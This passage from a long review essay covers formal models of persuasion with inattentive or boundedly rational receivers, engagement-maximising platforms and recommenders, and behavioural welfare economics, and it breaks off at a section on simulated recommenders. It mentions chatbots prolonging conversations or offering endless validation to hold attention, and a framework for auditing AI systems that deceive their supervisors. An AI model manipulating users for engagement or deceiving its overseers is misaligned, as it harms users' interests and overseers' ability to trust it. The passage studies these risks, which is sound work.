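All of this assumes that the person reads the message. The perfectly rational shopkeeper gains nothing from the warnings that are best for the marketplace, so if reading them takes any effort, he should ignore them. If checking for a warning costs him €1 per order, the marketplace has to leave him at least €1,200 on 1,200 orders to make checking worthwhile. It can do this by flagging 160 honest orders instead of 200.

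Dall'Ara (2024) proves a more general version of this result in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*. The receiver chooses how much effort to put into paying attention, and more effort makes her more likely to see the message. The sender does not know how hard she finds this effort or how good her alternatives are. A sender that uses censorship reveals more when paying attention is slightly hard for the receiver than when it is effortless.

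Competition can strengthen the effect. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2020) consider drug companies that market to doctors, who cannot read everything. They cite an estimate that skimming one month's research relevant to general practice would take 600 hours. In their model, two companies decide how much to reveal about their drugs, and a doctor decides how much of it to absorb. If absorbing information takes enough effort, both companies may reveal as much as she would have chosen to learn, because she studies only one drug and could switch to the other if its maker held back. When absorbing information takes little or no effort, the companies have no such reason to reveal everything.

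Economists disagree about what the receiver uses attention for. Jain and Whitmeyer explain that in a model by Bloedel and Segal she uses it to understand the sender's message, while in models by Wei and by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei she uses it to reduce her uncertainty about the world. Withholding information is not enough to identify a manipulator, because the sender in the model by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei wants the receiver to make the best decision and still, under some conditions, withholds information to steer her attention.

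These reassuring results depend on the sender being unable to change how much effort attention takes and gaining only from the receiver's final action. A designer who makes a setting hard to find violates the first condition, and a platform that earns money from attention itself violates the second.

### Who has trouble computing what

In this literature, "bounded rationality" can describe the receiver, the speaker, or the sender's search for the best strategy, and the consequences are quite different in each case.

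De Clippel and Zhang give a simple model of an overloaded receiver. She reasons perfectly if there are at most $K$ different messages she might get, and ignores every message if there are more. A sender never needs more messages than there are possible states of the world, so the limit does not hurt the sender if $K$ is at least the number of states. The marketplace has two states to report on, fraudulent and honest, so it needs only two messages.

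In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012), the speaker is the one with limited abilities. The listener announces a set of rules, called a codex, that the speaker's answers about himself must satisfy. The speaker knows the truth and is willing to lie, but he can construct a lie only by following the rules. He can change an answer only if a rule requires the new answer and that rule's conditions hold for both the truth and the answers he ends up giving.

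*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Glazer and Rubinstein in which an applicant answers three yes-or-no questions and the answers must satisfy six rules. Only no-no-no and yes-no-no satisfy all six. An applicant whose true answers are no-no-yes breaks the rule "if the first two are no, the third must be no", so he changes his third answer and is accepted. An applicant whose true answers are yes-no-yes breaks a different rule, which tells him to change his first answer to no. That gives no-no-yes, which is also unacceptable, and he does not think of changing his answers again. Five of the eight possible applicants fail in this way, although each could lie successfully by answering no-no-no or yes-no-no.

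Well-designed questions can therefore protect a listener from a speaker who cannot search very far, but they would give little protection from software, which could check all eight combinations instantly.

Conradie and colleagues generalise the model to any limit on which claims a speaker can make in which circumstances. The paper's name comes from the historian Baruch Halpern's principle for reading the boasts of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser. Halpern suggested asking what was the least the king could have done to make such a claim, since his audience would have rejected pure invention. This limit on lying comes from what the audience already knows rather than the speaker's lack of skill, so it could also bind a capable AI system. A listener who knows the limit can infer from a claim which situations would have allowed the speaker to make it. But a clever speaker may mislead the listener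 about the limit itself, as a conjuror does by letting the audience think they have spotted the trick. Conradie and colleagues suggest using the framework to audit AI systems that might deceive their supervisors, though they apply it only to a story about a businessman and a banker and to the biblical account of King David.

Finding the best way to persuade someone can also be computationally hard. When the receiver reasons perfectly, the sender loses nothing by only recommending an action, which makes the search much easier. Yang and Zhang show that this is no longer true when the receiver is imprecise. Even with two actions and three states, a sender that only makes recommendations may get half of what it could. They also prove that no algorithm can find the exact optimum for every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

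This difficulty gives people little protection because it concerns the hardest cases. Yang and Zhang give efficient exact algorithms for problems with few actions or few states, and a somewhat slower method that approximates the optimum in the rest. Pan and colleagues' learning algorithm also runs in polynomial time. The marketplace's problem has only two states and two actions and can be solved with a single division.

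## Models of platforms that profit from inattention, impulse and slow learning

Unlike the marketplace that sends fraud warnings, which gains only when the shopkeeper acts on one, a platform that sells advertising gains for as long as its users keep looking. It may therefore do better if they take a long time to find what they came for. Formal models of such platforms differ mainly in which limitation they assume the user has. In one model, the user's only limitation is that she reads at a finite speed.

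### Paying in attention

In Hébert and Zhong's model, the user ends up no better off than if she had never opened the platform. Their numerical example shows how this happens. A woman is choosing between two laptops, each equally likely to be the better one for her. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so a guess is worth zero on average. She values her time at 2 per hour. Most items in her feed have nothing to do with laptops, but eventually a review will favour one of the two, and she will then buy that laptop and leave the platform.

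The platform decides how often such reviews appear and how reliable they are. It cannot make them both frequent and reliable, because she can absorb only a limited amount of information per minute. Within that limit, the best reviews for her are right 73% of the time and take about 7 minutes to arrive. The platform earns money from her attention, so it prefers reviews that are rarer and more reliable.

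| Reviews | Right how often | Average wait | Value of her choice | Cost of waiting | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for her | 73.1% | 7 minutes | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more reliable | 91.6% | 24 minutes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Best for the platform | 92.4% | 25 minutes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

If it was worthwhile for her to open the feed, it is still worthwhile to stay after ten minutes without a review, because she has learned nothing about the laptops and a review is as likely to turn up in the next minute as it was in the first.

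The platform needs these sudden, decisive reviews. If it could change her mind only gradually, she would leave as soon as she was as sure as she wanted to be. Hébert and Zhong prove that, with only two possibilities to tell apart, such a platform can do no better than the policy she would have chosen herself, and she keeps the full 0.24. The result that she gains nothing depends on the platform being free to choose any pattern of information. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the platform does not need commitment. The user never expects to do better than break even, so the platform has no promise it would later be tempted to break.

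Hébert and Zhong also find that engagement maximisation leads to more extreme beliefs, meaning more confident ones. In the example, the user leaves 92% sure, although she would have preferred to stop at 73%. Her confidence is justified, because the review she relied on is right 92% of the time. They compare this to a "rabbit hole", in which a platform covers fewer topics in more depth than its user would choose.

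In the March 2026 version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong show that the effect on beliefs depends on which kinds of attention earn the platform money. If all attention does, the platform provides narrow and deep information. If only attention to irrelevant material does, such as clicks on advertisements, the platform mixes that material with just enough useful content to keep people there. The 2022 version gives an example of the second case, in which a teacher cares only about topics that are not on the test. The student becomes exactly as sure of the test material as he would have chosen to be and spends the rest of his time on the other topics, with no net benefit overall.

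The user breaks even by her own estimate. The same mathematics applies if she overrates what she will learn, but then she would actually lose.

### A self that wants one more clip

Kleinberg and colleagues assume less consistent users and a better-intentioned platform, which wants to please them but can observe only how long they stay.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every clip, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, she watches another whatever her reflective self thinks. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each clip it still wants more with probability $q$, and once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to it. Until then a clip is worth $v$ on average. For every clip she watches, she gives up $W$, the value of whatever else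 she could be doing.

On average she wants $1/(1-q)$ clips and then watches another $p/(1-p)$ because she cannot stop. If she opens the app at all, this gives

$$\text{clips watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value to her} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Take $q = 0.8$, $v = 1.6$ and $W = 1$. The late-night viewer then wants five clips and gains 0.6 from each.

| Moreishness | Clips watched | Value to her |
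|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | none (9 if she opened the app) | 0 (−1 if she opened the app) |

As the platform makes its clips more moreish, viewing rises from five clips to eight and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with zero value. They link the collapse to the familiar case of one of a platform's heaviest users announcing that they are deleting their account.

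Suppose the platform had instead improved its clips so that she wanted eight of them, with no moreishness. She would again watch eight clips, but they would be worth 4.8 to her instead of zero. Session length is the same in both cases, so a platform that wanted to tell them apart would need some other measure of unwanted use.

Moreishness is not always bad for her, because moreish clips may also be better. If the value of a clip rises with moreishness, say $v = 1.6 + 0.8p$, then her total value grows from 3 at $p = 0$ to 4 at $p = 0.5$. Beyond that it falls, reaching zero at about $p = 0.87$, where she watches between eleven and twelve clips. Up to $p = 0.5$, a platform that makes clips more moreish to increase viewing time also serves its user. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly conclude that the effects of design features like autoplay depend on what is playing.

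The model counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is open to dispute. It also assumes that the reflective self foresees what the impulsive self will do. The user therefore stays away if she expects to lose, so the app's value to her never falls below zero. A naive user, in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense, would expect to stop after five clips, so she would open the app even at $p = 0.8$ and lose 1 on average.

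### Products that look better than they are

Platforms can exploit failures of learning as well as failures of self-control. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, study a platform that offers a customer one product at a time and sets its price. Some products have "glossiness", their term for features that make a product seem better than it is. Their examples include mobile games like Candy Crush, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them succeed early on.

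Each product in the model is either good or worthless. Only worthless products produce bad news for the customer, and they all do eventually, but if one is glossy, the bad news cannot arrive until the gloss has worn off. The customer knows that some products are glossy, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as she uses them. She does not realise that the platform can use data on similar customers to work out which products are glossy for her, so she draws no conclusions from what it offers her.

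Suppose half of all products are good, and half of the worthless ones, but none of the good ones, start out glossy. Out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are worthless and glossy, and 25 are worthless but not glossy. The platform has two products for sale and knows that A is glossy and B is not. So A is certainly worthless, and B has a 50 in 75 chance of being good. The customer thinks each has a 50% chance of being good. If a good product is worth €1 a day to her, the platform can charge €0.50 a day for either.

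If gloss fades quickly, the platform offers B. Product A would soon disappoint her and she would stop paying for it, but she will probably keep paying for B. She pays €0.50 for something worth €0.67 on average, so she benefits from what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *helpfulness effect*.

If the gloss never fades, the platform offers A, because A cannot produce bad news, while B could at any time. Every day without bad news makes her more confident, which raises the price from €0.50 towards €0.67, even though A is worth nothing. This is the *manipulation effect*, and it can lead the platform to offer a glossy product even when she has a somewhat higher opinion of another one.

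Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the customer gains when a product's gloss fades fast enough and loses when it lasts long enough, while the platform profits from its data in either case. If the platform had known no more than she did, she would have broken even on average, because she would have paid what she believed each product was worth and her beliefs would have been right on average.

A wider range of products makes the manipulation worse, whereas in standard theory extra choice is good for consumers. In the example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product is 58% with three products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the result holds more generally when gloss is long-lasting, the customer has little idea which products are better, and the platform already has enough products.

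All the harm depends on the customer's failure to learn from what the platform offers. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as the model's only behavioural bias. They prefer to interpret it as ignorance, since most people do not know what platforms can infer about them. If the customer did draw conclusions from the offers, she might treat anything except the product she already rated highest as a trick. The platform could then no longer use its data to harm or help her.

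The model also assumes that she never directly observes how much good a product has done her, which is more plausible for a vitamin pill than for a film.

Of the philosophical accounts, the one by Susser and colleagues fits this model best, because the customer loses through her mistaken belief about what the platform is doing. Disclosure might correct that belief, but in the executive summary of *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu and colleagues are unsure that it would change people's behaviour much. They also think that limiting the size of platforms may be too blunt a tool, and that competition might not reduce manipulation unless consumers can recognise it.

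### What it takes to steer a feed

A user who knows that an algorithm is learning from her could try to train it to make better recommendations. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead she would have to think for this to be worthwhile. The user has two selves, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue.

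In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Each recommendation of calm music is worth 5 to her, and each recommendation of the singer is worth 4. Once she starts listening, she plays the singer for 30 minutes on average and calm music for 10. A service that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer if she always accepts. She has to turn the singer down more than two thirds of the time to make calm music the better choice for the service.

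How hard this is depends on other people. If enough users want what she wants, the service may recommend calm music from the start. But if most of the others really do prefer the singer, it will begin with the singer, and she has to show that she is different. Turning the singer down costs her 4 now and gains her 1 on each later recommendation, so she needs four later recommendations to recover the cost. In general she will steer the service only if she looks ahead over more than

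$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

recommendations, where $r_b$ is the value to her of the content she wants and $r_a$ the value of the tempting content. Here that is 5 / (5 − 4) = 5. (Shirali measures how far she looks ahead by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which she discounts each further recommendation.) If she is less patient than this, she accepts the singer every time, and the service has in effect trained her. A more patient user pays a fixed cost at the start and then gets what she wants.

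Raising the singer's value to 4.5 doubles the required horizon to 10, while lowering it to 1 reduces the horizon to 1.25. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting content is almost as good as what she wants, which is also when she loses the least per recommendation by not steering.

A small button for showing disinterest lowers the burden. If pressing it costs her $c$, and $k$ is her average listening time for calm music divided by that for the singer, the required horizon becomes

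$$\frac{r_b - (k\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}.$$

With $k = 1/3$ and $c = 0.1$, the horizon falls from 5 to about 3.8. Without the button, she can tell the service what she wants only by going without music, but if she presses it she can still accept the singer almost a third of the time. In the formula, the horizon gets shorter as the button takes less effort to press, so the button helps because the service sees the click, not because clicking takes effort.

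Shirali suggests the model also applies to chatbots. A company that charges for each call to its chatbot gains when an engineer who wanted a quick answer has a long conversation instead. A therapy chatbot that keeps offering emotional validation may hold people's attention longer while delaying their progress. These are illustrations rather than findings. The calculation also assumes that the user knows how much each kind of content is worth to her and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. A real user would have to discover what she values while the algorithm was still learning about her.

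### Replacing the user with an ideal one

Removing the user's limitation from each model can show how much of the harm comes from bounded rationality.

| Model | Change to the user | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hébert and Zhong | She can absorb any amount of information at once | She still only breaks even |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Her impulsive self never wants another clip | She watches only the clips she wants |
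| Acemoglu and colleagues | She draws conclusions from what the platform offers | The platform may be unable to use its data, for or against her |
| Shirali | She spends longest on what she values most | A service that maximises her time gives her what she wants |

Hébert and Zhong's user is the exception when she has unlimited capacity and the platform maximises the time she spends on it instead of her attention. She could learn at once which laptop is better, but the platform makes her wait, for 30 minutes on average with the numbers above, and then tells her the whole truth. Certainty is worth 1 to her, and waiting lowers her payoff by 1. Her loss comes from the platform's control over when she finds out, not from a mistake or slow reading.

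This counts against equating manipulation with the exploitation of mistakes, or even of limitations. A defender of that view could answer that the platform is not manipulating anyone and is acting like a monopolist that charges a high price. Hébert and Zhong's comparison with money gives this answer some support. If the user could pay in money, the platform would send her the 7-minute reviews, because it could charge most for those, and it might still charge so much that she gained nothing. But charging her money would not waste her time, whereas she spends 18 of her 25 minutes on the feed only because the platform prolonged her search.

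Whether a user is harmed depends on the baseline. Users in all four models can be worse off than if they had chosen their own feed or products with the platform's knowledge. Compared with staying away, Hébert and Zhong's user and Kleinberg and colleagues' user lose nothing on average, because both correctly foresee what will happen and can refuse to start. Acemoglu and colleagues' customer, the one with a false belief about what the platform is doing, can end up worse off than if she had never visited it.

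## Deciding what is against a person's interests

Modellers need a welfare standard, a rule for what is good for a person, before they can say that a platform harms its users. In their model of a platform and a divided user, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Economists have traditionally avoided that decision by assuming that people are better off with whatever they choose, but this doesn't settle what is good for someone whose choices conflict. Suppose the late-night viewer decides over breakfast to read an article at midnight, then watches clips instead when midnight comes. Her choices don't show whether a feed that draws her towards the clips has harmed her. Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge people's welfare in such cases.

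### Respecting choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to follow people's choices wherever those choices agree. They describe a choice situation as a set of options $X$ together with an "ancillary condition" $d$. This is a feature of the situation, such as the time of day or the default option, that may affect what someone picks but should not matter to an outsider judging the result. Option $x$ is better than option $y$ if the person never picks $y$ when $x$ is available:

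$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X.$$

$C(X,d)$ is what she is willing to pick, and $G$ contains the situations that count.

Suppose the viewer's options for midnight are an article, clips and a shopping channel, and she never picks the shopping channel when anything else is available.

| Situations that count | Article or clips? | Clips or shopping channel? |
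|---|---|---|
| Morning and midnight | No ranking | Clips are better |
| Morning only | The article is better | Clips are better |
| Midnight only | Clips are better | Clips are better |

A feed that replaced her clips with the shopping channel would make her worse off whichever situations count. But whether drawing her from the article to the clips harms her depends entirely on which row is right. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a case with the same structure. Some people would discount the choice made in the moment as a lapse of self-control. Others would discount the earlier choice, because people planning ahead may overthink a pleasure they can appreciate properly only when it arrives. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle which choice to discount.

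They prove that their criterion never ranks anything in a set above an option that the person picked from that set in a situation that counts. Among all criteria with this property, theirs ranks the most pairs. So if midnight choices count, nobody can use the criterion to fault a feed for giving the viewer what she picks at midnight. In some settings the criterion amounts to giving each of a person's selves a veto, which is also the idea behind ParetoUD.

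To reach a verdict, someone has to exclude a situation. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which people misunderstand their options, and would look for evidence of the misunderstanding other than the choices themselves. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit, because they plainly had not noticed the traffic. By this rule, the midnight choice would not count if the app had disguised an hour-long compilation as a short clip. But if the viewer knows what she is about to watch and how tired she will be, she has not misunderstood her options, and present bias alone gives no reason to exclude her choice.

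Addiction is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel argue that cues associated with a drug make the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction, so choices made near those cues rest on badly processed information. One could argue for excluding the midnight choice because autoplay has a similar effect, but that would need evidence. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest excluding situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". That is sensible in welfare economics, but a definition of manipulation that relied on it would be circular.

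They also consider reducing conflict by counting only choices that settle a whole plan at once. They prove that, in the standard model of present bias, the best plan is then always the one the person would choose at the very beginning. The earliest self prevails because later selves cannot choose the past, not because it is wiser. Suppose a viewer plans twenty minutes of news at breakfast and clips at midnight. At breakfast, she would rather have nineteen minutes of news and the article at midnight. By midnight, breakfast is over and she can no longer choose between the two plans, so her breakfast choice is the only one that can be counted.

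### Learning from people who choose consistently

Platforms usually see each person in only one version of a choice, so they cannot tell who would choose differently in another version. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that group data can still be used to estimate how many people would. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. Suppose the company assigned customers to the two policies at random, and that making an option the default never turns anyone away from it. Then 40% would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and the remaining 25% would follow the default.

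Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently get what they prefer. Of the 75% of customers who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to share. The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so the proportion of all customers who prefer to share could be from 40% to 65%. If some people choose the opposite of whichever default they are given, the range widens to between 5% and 100%.

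A narrower answer requires an assumption about the people whom the default sways, such as that they want the same things as consistent choosers of similar age and education. But Goldin and Reck found in workplace pension data that employees' sensitivity to the default was related to whether they wanted to enrol, so the two groups can want different things. Researchers could also distract some customers, for instance by having them memorise a long number, and study the people who become inconsistent as a result.

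The time of a choice can also serve as the frame. If 30% of users pick clips in the morning and 70% do at midnight, then 30% always pick clips, 30% always pick articles and 40% switch. The late-night viewer is one of those who switch. A feed that exploits present bias works on these people, and the method can infer their preferences only by extrapolating from users who choose consistently.

The method also fails if the same bias operates in every situation the researchers observe. Suppose a platform tests autoplay by switching it on for half its users, but records their behavior only at midnight. Some users would watch clips with or without autoplay. Goldin and Reck's assumption implies that these users prefer clips, although present bias may be affecting them in both conditions. The platform could repeat this test many times without detecting the bias.

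### Is there a rational self to recover?

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who do this model each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions. The three object that psychology gives no support for such an agent, and that rational choice needs a psychological explanation as much as error does.

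In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who were given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't infer from that which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", suggest judging such choices by what Joe would pick with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a being, SuperReasoner, who has all of these and is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but there may be no way to calculate which matters more for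 him. If so, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and his choices can depend on the display without any error in his reasoning. If rationality required a fixed preference, SuperReasoner might have to invent one arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has presumably made a mistake. The same applies to the shopkeeper who over-reacts to fraud warnings, because he wants to make money and loses it. The viewer's choice between clips and an article is more like the choice between cake and fruit.

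Hausman replied that some mistakes can be identified without assuming an inner agent. He imagines a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for her, but binges anyway and regrets it each time. Her other attitudes are evidence that she would avoid the binges if she were rational. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticised. A defender of purification can also say that a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent, however her mind works. But there is usually more than one way to become consistent, since the viewer could either give up the clips or stop caring about sleep.

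Bernheim and Rangel are in a stronger position, at least before they exclude any choices, because they try to respect choices directly and make no claim about hidden preferences. Thoma (2020) argues that their framework survives the critique if economists rethink its moral foundations. Infante and colleagues had already argued that excluding choices made with impaired reasoning is itself a kind of purification, and that without such exclusions the criterion is not much help.

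Measuring well-being directly would avoid the need to infer it from choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) counts this among the main proposals but finds serious conceptual problems with it. Infante and colleagues point out that reports of happiness also depend on context, since people give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time.

### Counting opportunities instead

In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden sets out his own alternative, which does not rely on preferences and treats opportunity and responsibility as valuable in themselves. In a review of Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, Godden quotes the principle that, from each citizen's own point of view, "more opportunity for that person is better than less". Sugden models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers, and finds that it satisfies his criterion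 in equilibrium.

By this standard, a feed that deletes its articles harms the viewer. A feed that starts a clip automatically but keeps the articles one tap away seems not to harm her, since she can still do everything she could do before. Much of what people complain about in platforms therefore doesn't count as harm under this criterion. The criterion is also hard to apply when a redesign removes some options and adds others. A viewer who wants an app that locks at eleven is asking for fewer opportunities at midnight, although Sugden could count the choice to install the lock as one more opportunity.

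*Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but argues that it draws too little on psychology, including in its idea of agency. In his response to critics of the book, Sugden maintains that opportunity takes priority over welfare and over particular parts of well-being, such as health or a feeling of agency. This follows from his contractarian approach, which looks for rules that each person could accept from her own point of view instead of asking what a benevolent planner should do for her.

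### What behaviour alone cannot show

An AI system that learns from behaviour faces the same problem without an economist to exclude situations for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more data would not solve it. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward function, which represents what she wants, and $p$ is her planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The pair fits her if

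$$p(R) = \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is her policy, meaning what she does in every possible situation. They assume that the system already knows $\pi$ perfectly.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The late-night viewer's behaviour fits all of these pairs:

| What she wants | How she turns her wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To do whatever she is doing at each moment | Perfectly |
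| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her wants |
| To avoid everything she does | By always picking the worst option |
| Some entertainment and a good night's sleep | With present bias |
| Boredom and exhaustion | As a present-biased person with the opposite wants would |

Most people would find only the fourth description reasonable, but all five predict the same behaviour in every situation. This ambiguity can matter a lot, because whatever the system does for her, it will fall well short of the best possible result under some reward function that fits her behaviour. That shortfall is at least half as large as the worst any system could produce.

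Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the behaviour, so its program can hardly be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The first three descriptions need only a few lines more than that, so they are among the simplest available. The fifth is about as simple as the fourth because it only reverses two signs. These results assume a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

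Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the reasonable description is more complex than the first three. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favor the first three descriptions over the reasonable one.

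A system therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about wants or rationality that nobody can derive from observation. The economists' methods depend on them too. For example, Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently get what they prefer. This rules out a person who always picks the option she likes least, but no record of choices could prove that such a person doesn't exist.

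Researchers have tried several assumptions of this kind. One is that errors are noise. Another is that the person has a particular form of bias, such as short-sightedness, whose size researchers estimate together with the person's preferences. *Human irrationality* takes this second approach, which requires researchers to tell the software which bias to look for.

The method in *More Than Irrational* estimates a user's memory by assuming that she does as well as it allows. This assumption excludes all the perverse planners in the table, and it is plausible for someone finding her way through a maze. It would be less safe for a person whose goals are unclear. If she took a long route because she liked the view, software that assumed she wanted the shortest one would underestimate her memory. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that this approach could succeed in general. Many biases might turn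 out to be the best use of limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved, but using that to infer preferences would require assuming that people want what evolution selected for.

Another possibility is to examine how the person's brain produces their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table, calling a bet with a strong hand. She may want Bob's money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, although the two wants are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might reveal which one she had, provided that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out what each part represents.

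People often agree fairly well about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which software might learn. But these judgements vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements of her own values can change with the order in which she is asked about them.

### Asking people what they want to want

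One possible approach is to ask people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to enjoy clips less or to acquire a taste for opera. Ashton and Franklin argued in 2022 that recommenders cannot avoid manipulating preferences without knowing their users' meta-preferences. Knowing them would also help with the language tutor, whom tests of influence alone wrongly flag, because the pupil wants the changes the tutor brings about. The late-night viewer presumably does not want to become someone who cannot stop watching.

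Bernheim and Rangel doubt that such higher-order choices can settle a conflict. Suppose the viewer has to decide whether her morning choice or her midnight choice will take effect. She must decide before midnight, when the clips are still far off, so she is in much the same position as in the morning. Her answer is one more choice, and her choices cannot justify the judgement that it should override the others. Asking her to choose between the higher-order choice and the original one adds a third level, and there is no natural place to stop.

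This argument shows that choices alone cannot justify deferring to meta-preferences, but it does not show that deferring is wrong. People can also express a meta-preference while they are tempted, not just through choices made in advance. If the viewer says at midnight, with a clip playing, that she wishes she didn't want to watch it, her complaint cannot be dismissed as overthinking from a distance, because she makes it while she is tempted. Platforms could collect such statements, though a system that can change what people want might also change what they wish they wanted.

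### Manipulation as loss through a bias

With a welfare standard $W$, it is possible to write manipulation as a loss that a person suffers because of a bias:

$$M = \big[W(\pi_0, b) - W(\pi, b)\big] - \big[W(\pi_0, 0) - W(\pi, 0)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, $b$ is the person's bias, and 0 means no bias. The first bracket is how much the system harms her. The second is how much it would have harmed someone without the bias, and subtracting it removes any harm that did not depend on the bias.

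The shopkeeper who over-reacts to fraud warnings is €3,000 worse off than with no warnings. A perfect Bayesian who received the same warnings would ignore them and lose nothing, so $M$ is €3,000. For the shopkeeper who under-reacts, $M$ is zero, because a Bayesian would respond to his warnings exactly as he does. Neither result changes if the baseline is accurate warnings instead of silence. Since $W$ is money, most schools of thought could accept both results.

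In the viewer's case, however, the sign of $M$ depends on the choice of $W$. In the earlier example of present bias, a clip gave her 3 units of pleasure at once and 4 units of tiredness the next day. Suppose the feed offers it at eleven, and the baseline is a feed that closes at eleven. With $\beta = 0.7$ she watches, but without the bias she would decline. If $W$ counts both days equally, she loses 1 unit and $M = 1$. If $W$ is her own judgement at eleven, watching is worth 0.2 to her, so $M = -0.2$ and the feed has slightly benefited her by that measure.

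Armstrong and Mindermann give a related definition, in which a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function less well than it would in the best situation the system could have created. They note that this has no natural zero, since a system that merely fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. The definition also depends on which planner and reward function someone assigns to her. If people buy a product after seeing manipulative advertisements, their behaviour is also consistent with really liking it, so a system may conclude that they do.

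| Approach | The welfare standard, $W$ | The person without the bias, $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | A partial ranking, with gaps wherever choices that count conflict | The same person in situations where she understands her options |
| Goldin and Reck | The preferences of consistent choosers, extended to others by assumption | Someone whose choice does not change with the frame |
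| Preference purification | The preferences she would have without errors of reasoning | The purified person, who is also the source of $W$ |
| Infante and colleagues | Available for cases like electricity tariffs, but often undefined | Rejected as a general standard, since she may have no settled preference to reveal |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | Replaced by the range of options open to her | Not needed |
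| Armstrong and Mindermann | Impossible to infer from behaviour without normative assumptions | Impossible to infer for the same reason |
| Meta-preferences | The wishes she wants to have | Someone who acts on those wishes |

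## Simulated recommenders: learning to change users and being penalised for it

A system may have an incentive to change people but never learn how. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary learning algorithms do learn this, but few researchers would let a recommender learn to polarise real readers. They have instead trained recommenders on simulated readers whose tastes change by known rules. They have also used these simulations to test two remedies: penalising a system for changing people, and removing what it gains by doing so.

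### Changing the audience instead of predicting it

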